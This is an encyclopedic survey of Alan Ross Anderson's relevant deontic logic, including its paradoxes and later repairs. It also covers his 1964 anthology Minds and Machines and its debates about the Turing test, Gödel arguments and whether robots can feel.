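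If □ covers only what is still open to Ann, on the grounds that the robbery has already happened, then S is true in every situation under consideration, ◇¬S fails, and everything becomes obligatory. It is better to give each person a separate S, since the robbery is not Ann's violation. This clears Ann but not a repentant robber who bandages his own victim, because his helping still implies that he has violated a norm. S seems to need tying to particular norms or circumstances as well as to people. *An Andersonian Deontic Logic with Contextualized Sanctions* (Beirlaen and Straßer, 2012) offers a variant of Anderson's reduction in which sanctions depend on context.

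Another objection comes from strict implication. If p is necessary, ¬p is impossible and so strictly implies everything, including S. This makes every necessary truth obligatory, so it ought to be that 2+2=4, and that Ann either returns the book or doesn't. Many logicians accept this as harmless, since nobody can violate such an obligation. Others avoid it. In a 2001 book, Belnap and his co-authors restricted what can follow O, and wrote that "we are under no obligation to see to it that 2+2=4".

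### The relevant version of 1967

Anderson already had a logic in which impossible statements do not imply everything. In *Some nasty problems in the formal logic of ethics* (1967), he replaced strict implication with the relevant implication of R. He also wrote V, for "the violation" or "the bad thing", instead of S:

OA = ¬A → V

Now A is obligatory if its failure relevantly implies a violation, V. To prove "A or not A" obligatory, one would have to prove that its negation implies V, but the two share no variable, so R has no such theorem. For the same reason, an impossible act is not automatically forbidden. Anderson had thus recovered von Wright's view that logic alone makes nothing obligatory or forbidden in this way.

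The change also limits what follows from conflicting duties. Suppose Ann has promised to be in two places at once, so that A and ¬A are both obligatory. In the strict version, a violation becomes unavoidable, which makes everything obligatory. In the relevant version, the conflict implies V, since Ann will break a promise whatever she does, but V does not imply that an unrelated B is obligatory. Ensuring that every obligation is also permitted requires a further axiom, ¬(¬V→V), which Anderson called the axiom of avoidance. It means roughly that the absence of a violation does not itself imply a violation.

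Relevance does not solve the Good Samaritan paradox. "Ann helps him, and he has been robbed" relevantly implies "he has been robbed", so if the robbery implies V, the whole statement does too. The relevant version also shares another oddity with standard deontic logic. Since A implies "A or B" in R, if Ann ought to return the book, then she ought to return it or burn it.

The relevant version also has a new problem. As noted earlier, A→((A→B)→B) is a theorem of R but not of E. Putting V in place of B gives a theorem about obligation:

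1. A → ((A→V) → V) is a theorem of R.
2. A→V means that A is forbidden, or ¬PA, where P means "it is permitted that". So A → (¬PA → V).
3. ¬PA→V is the definition of OPA. So A → OPA.

In words, whatever is the case ought to be permitted. Lokhorst (2008), in *Anderson’s Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems*, gives the example that if there is slavery, it is forbidden to forbid slavery. The theorem also derives an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers think no logic should do.

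Line 1 is unproblematic, because if A is true and A implies a violation, then there is a violation. The problem is treating A→V as a prohibition. R's arrow does not express necessity, so A→V may hold merely because of how things happen to be, while a prohibition is supposed to apply whether or not anyone obeys it.

The lack of necessity causes a related problem. In Anderson's system, if A implies B, then OA implies OB, even when the link between A and B is accidental. Suppose that Ann ought to return the book by Friday, and that if she does, she will miss her train. If R's arrow captures this ordinary "if", it follows that she ought to miss her train.

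### Responses and repairs

Robert McArthur in 1981, Edwin Mares in 1992 and Lou Goble in 2001 all objected to principles of this sort. Goble used the Routley–Meyer models to work out exactly which principles about O follow from Anderson's definition. Lokhorst later showed that adding two axioms to R is enough: (A→B)→(OA→OB) and O(OA→A). The second axiom seems reasonable, but together they yield A→OPA, so Lokhorst thinks the first should be replaced with a weaker rule, on which OA implies OB when A→B is a *theorem*.

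Mares and Goble put the necessity back and kept the relevance:

OA = □(¬A → V)

This blocks the slavery argument. To derive OPA from A, one would now have to show that (A→V)→V, or something like it, holds *necessarily*, and the truth of A alone does not show that. Ann's train is no longer a problem either, because the link between returning the book and missing the train is not necessary. Necessary truths still do not become obligatory, since the arrow inside the box is still relevant implication. This seems to be the best version of Anderson's definition, though the Good Samaritan paradox still applies to it.

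Relevance logic also improves a much older system, the first formal deontic logic, which the Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published in 1926. Mally used classical logic, and in his system A and OA turned out to be equivalent, so that whatever is so ought to be so, and the reverse. Lokhorst (1999), in *Ernst Mally's Deontik (1926)*, rebuilt the system on relevance logic. Neither A→OA nor OA→A is a theorem of the rebuilt system, which is closely related to Anderson's.

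A harder test is a puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. These four statements seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Standard deontic logic cannot formalize them in a way that keeps them both consistent and independent. One formalization implies that Jones both ought to tell them and ought not to, while in others one statement follows from another.

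The conflict remains in Anderson's relevant version, where "it ought to be that if A, then B" is equivalent to "if A, then it ought to be that B", so rewriting either conditional makes no difference. The first two statements imply that Jones ought to tell them, and the last two imply that he ought not to.

In *Relevant Deontic Logic Reconsidered* (2026), Standefer takes up this puzzle and, like Goble in a 1999 paper, treats O as a basic symbol instead of defining it through V. Goble rejected the principle that whatever is obligatory is permitted, to make room for conflicts of duty. Standefer replies that a relevance logician can keep the principle. A conflict then produces a contradiction, but the contradiction does not make everything obligatory. This may not satisfy someone who thinks that conflicting duties are difficult but consistent.

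Standefer's minimal system has three principles about O. If A and B are each obligatory, so is "A and B"; if A→B is a theorem, so is OA→OB; and whatever is obligatory is permitted. He leaves out the rule that theorems are obligatory, as von Wright would have wanted. He also leaves out the principle that lets one infer OB from O(A→B) and OA. When the underlying logic is R, this principle returns in a slightly different form, because R proves (A∧(A→B))→B. With a weaker relevance logic it does not return, and Chisholm's four statements can then be both consistent and independent. The puzzle therefore gives some reason to use a relevance logic, but it counts against R, the one Anderson chose.

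Standefer also found that a common way of modelling obligation does not suit relevance logic. In classical deontic logic, one can pick a single set of ideal worlds and count A as obligatory if it is true in all of them. In Routley–Meyer models, this makes (Op∧¬Op)→q valid, although the two sides share no variable. He therefore lets the set of ideal worlds vary from point to point. Many logicians think Chisholm's puzzle requires conditional obligation, which Standefer leaves for future work.

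### Prudence and legal rights

In 1968 Anderson applied the same method to prudence, in what he called *eubouliatic* logic. He added a constant G, "the good thing", to R and defined "it is without risk that A" as A→G. In his chess example, White can make any of the twenty possible opening moves without risk of breaking the rules. Anderson meant only this kind of risk, not the risk of making a bad move. He used "without risk" to define "heedless", "cautious" and "risky", though he said he was far from satisfied with these terms.

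Lokhorst found a serious flaw in this definition. If A implies the good thing, then so does "A and B", whatever B is. So if it is safe for John to drink a glass of water, it is safe for him to drink it and detonate a bomb. A legal opening move in chess also doesn't guarantee that nobody has broken the rules, because someone may have put two extra kings on the board. Lokhorst proposed instead that A is safe if it does not imply the bad thing, ¬(A→V). This solves the bomb problem, but it is the same as Anderson's definition of "permitted", so it brings back the theorem about slavery in a new form: if A is true, then it is disastrous for A to be disastrous.

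Lokhorst did not claim to have captured safety in general. The *Oxford English Dictionary* lists eleven senses of the word, and he doubted that a logic with one added constant could adequately express ideas that involve causes, probabilities and time.

Anderson's 1970 paper, "The Logic of Hohfeldian Propositions", dealt with duties that one person owes to another. Op does not show who is owed the duty, so "it ought to be that Ann returns the book" leaves out the library's claim on her. The jurist Wesley Hohfeld had sorted such relations into pairs, which Latta sets out in *Hohfeldian Rights, Duties, Privileges, and No-Rights*. If Ann has a duty to the library to return the book, the library has a right that she return it. If she has the privilege of keeping it until Friday, the library has what Hohfeld called a "no-right" that she not keep it until then. The *Table des matières de l'année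 1970* (1970) of the journal *Logique et Analyse* lists a printed discussion of Anderson's paper with five other participants, including the legal philosophers Ota Weinberger and Chaïm Perelman.

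## The anthology Minds and Machines and its arguments about machine thought

While still at Yale, Anderson edited *Minds and Machines* (1964), a 114-page paperback on whether machines can think. Prentice-Hall published it in its Contemporary Perspectives in Philosophy series. The subject was fashionable. In 1966 the psychologist George A. Miller joked in The Public Interest that dozens of articles and books with titles like "Minds, Machines, and Other Things" were appearing daily, and he attributed this to the arrival of computers.

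In PaperBackSwap's *Book Reviews of Minds and Machines*, a reader lists the contents as an introduction by Anderson followed by papers by Alan Turing, Michael Scriven, J. R. Lucas, Keith Gunderson, Hilary Putnam, Paul Ziff, J. J. C. Smart and Ninian Smart. Other publications give page numbers for Lucas (43–59) and Putnam (72–97) that fit this order. The book ends with a six-page bibliography. The papers date from 1950 to 1964, and all but Putnam's came from British philosophy journals.

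A year earlier, the computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had published *Computers and Thought*, a collection that also reprinted Turing's paper. Much of it described working programs, such as Herbert Gelernter's for proving geometry theorems and Arthur Samuel's for playing checkers. Anderson's contributors, apart from Turing, were philosophers, and they argued about what such programs could ever show.

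Anderson's introduction does not seem to be freely available online, and later discussions of the book do not report his own view of machine minds. His view is hard to infer from the papers he chose, since Lucas and Ziff argue against machine minds, Turing and J. J. C. Smart argue for them, and Putnam is mainly interested in a different question.

### Turing's game and Gunderson's rocks

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) argued that "Can machines think?" was a bad question as it stood. If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words, an opinion poll could settle it, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with one about a game. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who questions them both to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would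 go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

Doing well in this game is meant to be sufficient, but not necessary, for a machine to count as thinking in the everyday sense of the word. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* points out that a machine that does badly may still think.

Gunderson denied that passing Turing's test was sufficient for thinking. In his parody of the test, an interrogator puts a foot through a hole in the wall, someone on the other side steps on it, and the interrogator has to say whether it was the man or the woman. The man is then replaced with a box that drops rocks on the interrogator's toes. Even if the interrogator goes wrong as often as before, nobody would conclude that rocks can imitate people. The same result can come about in very different ways, and Gunderson thought that the way matters. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy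 had raised a similar worry in 1956, that a machine could in principle store a reply to every possible input and so pass the test without doing anything that most people would call thinking.

Gunderson also complained that the game tests only one ability. He compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" and then demonstrates only that it picks up dust. This seems unfair to Turing, who chose questions and answers partly because they let an interrogator test many abilities, by asking about poetry, chess or arithmetic. Gunderson's example of the rocks is harder to dismiss, because it raises the question of whether any amount of outward success is enough to show that something thinks.

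Machines can now play a version of the game well. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute, three-way conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which applies a stricter standard, no reported test has followed Turing's own specifications. Gunderson's objection applies either way, because it concerns what a success would prove.

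### Lucas, Putnam and Gödel's theorem

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), Lucas tried to prove that no machine could be an adequate model of the mind. If he was right, the mind is not a computer (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*).

Gödel's first theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of a definite set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. For any such system that is consistent and strong enough for simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a formula that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system proved it, the formula would be false, and the system would have proved a falsehood. So the system cannot prove it, which is exactly what the formula says, and the formula is true. Lucas applied this to machines as follows:

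1. A machine has a definite number of kinds of operation and of initial assumptions. One can write these down as rules and axioms, so the machine corresponds to a formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a Gödel formula that it cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this formula is true.
4. So there is something that the person can do and the machine cannot.

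Adding the missing formula to the machine's axioms creates a new machine with a Gödel formula of its own. Lucas replied that even if the machine is programmed to keep adding such formulas, the enlarged system still has one it cannot prove. Adding a random element does not help either. If the machine chooses at random only among operations that keep it consistent, the argument still applies, and if it can choose any operation, it will hardly seem intelligent.

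Turing had already replied to an objection of this kind that a person can triumph over one machine at a time, but never over all machines at once. Lucas thought this missed the point. He described the dispute as a game in which the mechanist goes first and must propose a particular machine as a model of the mind. Lucas then finds something that this machine cannot do. He granted that machines might outdo people in nearly every other respect, so the success of computers at mathematics does not in itself refute him.

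In a later retrospect on *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas explained why he had used Gödel's theorem rather than Turing's, which was easier to prove and applied directly to machines. Gödel's theorem also showed that the unprovable formula is *true*, and Lucas thought truth had an evident bearing on the nature of mind.

Putnam's paper comes after Lucas's in the anthology, but he published it a year earlier, in 1960. He was answering a simpler version of the argument. He wrote that a person can prove only that *if* a given machine is consistent, its Gödel formula is true. The machine can prove this conditional too. To prove the formula itself, the person has to know that the machine is consistent, and nobody is likely to be able to prove that if the machine is very complicated.

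Lucas saw that he had to address consistency, because Gödel had proved in his second theorem that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Lucas pointed out that this rules out only a formal proof inside the system. People can have good informal reasons for thinking that they are consistent, and he argued that they must assume it to think at all. If the machine accurately models a consistent mind, it must be consistent too.

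This does not fully answer Putnam. Suppose my mind works like a machine with an enormously long program. I may be right to trust my own reasoning, but if someone shows me the program, I may have no idea that it describes me, and so no reason to think it consistent. Putnam made a similar point decades later against the physicist Roger Penrose, who had revived the Gödel argument. A mechanist can believe that the mind is some machine without being able to say which one, and Lucas's game gives no reason to think this belief false, even if Lucas insists that the mechanist must name a machine and vouch for it.

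Lucas reported another suggestion that Putnam made in a private conversation, that people might be *inconsistent* machines, in which case Gödel's theorem would not apply to them. Lucas answered that people treat their contradictions as mistakes and try to get rid of them. He added that an inconsistent system proves everything, whereas people are not prepared to say just anything.

Lucas's second answer depends on explosion, so it does not apply to a machine that reasons in E or R. Lucas considered machines with special rules to contain a contradiction, such as discarding the longer of two conflicting proofs. He objected that they would accept an argument on one occasion and refuse it on another. Relevance logic avoids this objection because it uses the same rules of entailment in every case. His first answer still has some force, because a machine that was content with its contradictions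 would not be much like a person.

Gödel takes up only a small part of Putnam's paper, which is mainly about the relation between mind and body. He approached it through Turing's abstract computing machines, which one can describe completely with a table of instructions. Here is a very simple one, which reads a row of squares containing 1s and 0s:

| State | If it reads 1 | If it reads 0 |
|---|---|---|
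| Working | Move right and keep working | Print 1 and stop |

If the machine starts at the left end of a row of 1s, it adds one more 1 to the row. The table gives the machine's states and their order, but does not specify whether the machine consists of relays, valves or clerks with pencils. Putnam thought that thoughts and brain processes differ in a similar way. One can ask whether a machine's "working" state is the same as a certain switch being on, just as philosophers ask whether pain is the same as a certain event in the brain. Since nobody would conclude from the first question that the machine has a soul, he argued that the second is no evidence that people have one.

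This argument does not require the machine to think, so Putnam could make it without taking Turing's side. He later developed the comparison into functionalism, the theory that something is a mental state because of its role in the whole system, not because of the material that realises it.

### Whether robots can feel

Turing's game tests conversation, which may have little to do with consciousness. Scriven discussed this problem in "The Mechanical Concept of Mind", first published in 1953. He held that a machine could match human behaviour without being conscious, so his paper belongs with Ziff's on the sceptical side, although it follows Turing's in the book. His views later softened, and in a 1960 paper he proposed building a robot that could not lie, teaching it English, and asking it whether it had feelings.

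Ziff argued in 1959 that robots cannot have feelings because they are not alive, and only living creatures can literally feel anything. "There could be a broken-down robot but not a dead one", he wrote. He also argued that a robot's behaviour shows what its engineer wanted and not how the robot feels. An engineer can make a robot act tired after a day's work, but can just as easily make it act tired after lifting a feather, or never.

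J. J. C. Smart, who defended the view that mental states are brain states, attacked the distinction between living things and artefacts. He argued that if the story of Adam and Eve were literally true, they would be artefacts made by God, but nobody would infer that they had no feelings. He also imagined machines that build copies of themselves with small variations, and so evolve by natural selection. After enough generations, it would be hard to say why these machines were not alive. Smart's brother Ninian, better known for his work on religion, also replied to Ziff, in "Robots Incorporated", the last paper in the book.

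Smart's examples are good objections to the claim about life. If "living" means only that nobody made the thing, it seems irrelevant to feeling. If it means having a metabolism or being able to die, Ziff needs to explain why feelings depend on that, and it isn't enough to say that we don't normally speak of tired machines. The argument about programming is better, because it gives a reason to distrust a robot's complaints even if robots could in principle have feelings. But evolution and upbringing also shape how people behave when they are tired, so the fact that a robot's behavior was programmed cannot by itself show that it has no feelings.

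Okamoto (2018), in *"The Feeling of Robots" Debate*, observed that Ziff's argument does not depend on any particular technology. Advances in robotics since 1959 have therefore not settled it. Okamoto thought the argument worth revisiting because later writers had raised similar objections to robot ethics.

### Reviews and later use

Stanley Paluch (1965), of the University of Alberta, reviewed *Minds and Machines* in the Canadian journal *Dialogue*, when the book cost $2.45. A review of Putnam's paper in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, *Hilary Putnam. Minds and machines* (1971), cites the text in Anderson's volume first and the 1960 original only as its source.

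Lecturers used the book too. The University of St Andrews' *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a slide for an artificial intelligence course, refers students to Lucas's paper in Anderson's edition. It lists "Minds have no limit on their abilities" among his premises, which is more than he needed, since he claimed only that for each machine there is something a mind can do that the machine cannot. Saygin, Cicekli and Akman still thought Gunderson's examples of the rocks and the vacuum cleaner worth discussing in *Turing Test*, their survey of fifty years of debate.

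The philosopher John Haugeland conceived *Mind Design* (1981), his widely read collection on philosophy and artificial intelligence, as a sequel to Anderson's book. He chose only essays written after it. Akman's 1998 review of the successor, *Mind Design II*, quotes Haugeland's acknowledgements, where he wrote that "there could be no replacing the classic articles in that little volume". When Haugeland revised the collection in 1997, he added Turing's paper, perhaps because he could no longer expect readers to have Anderson's book.
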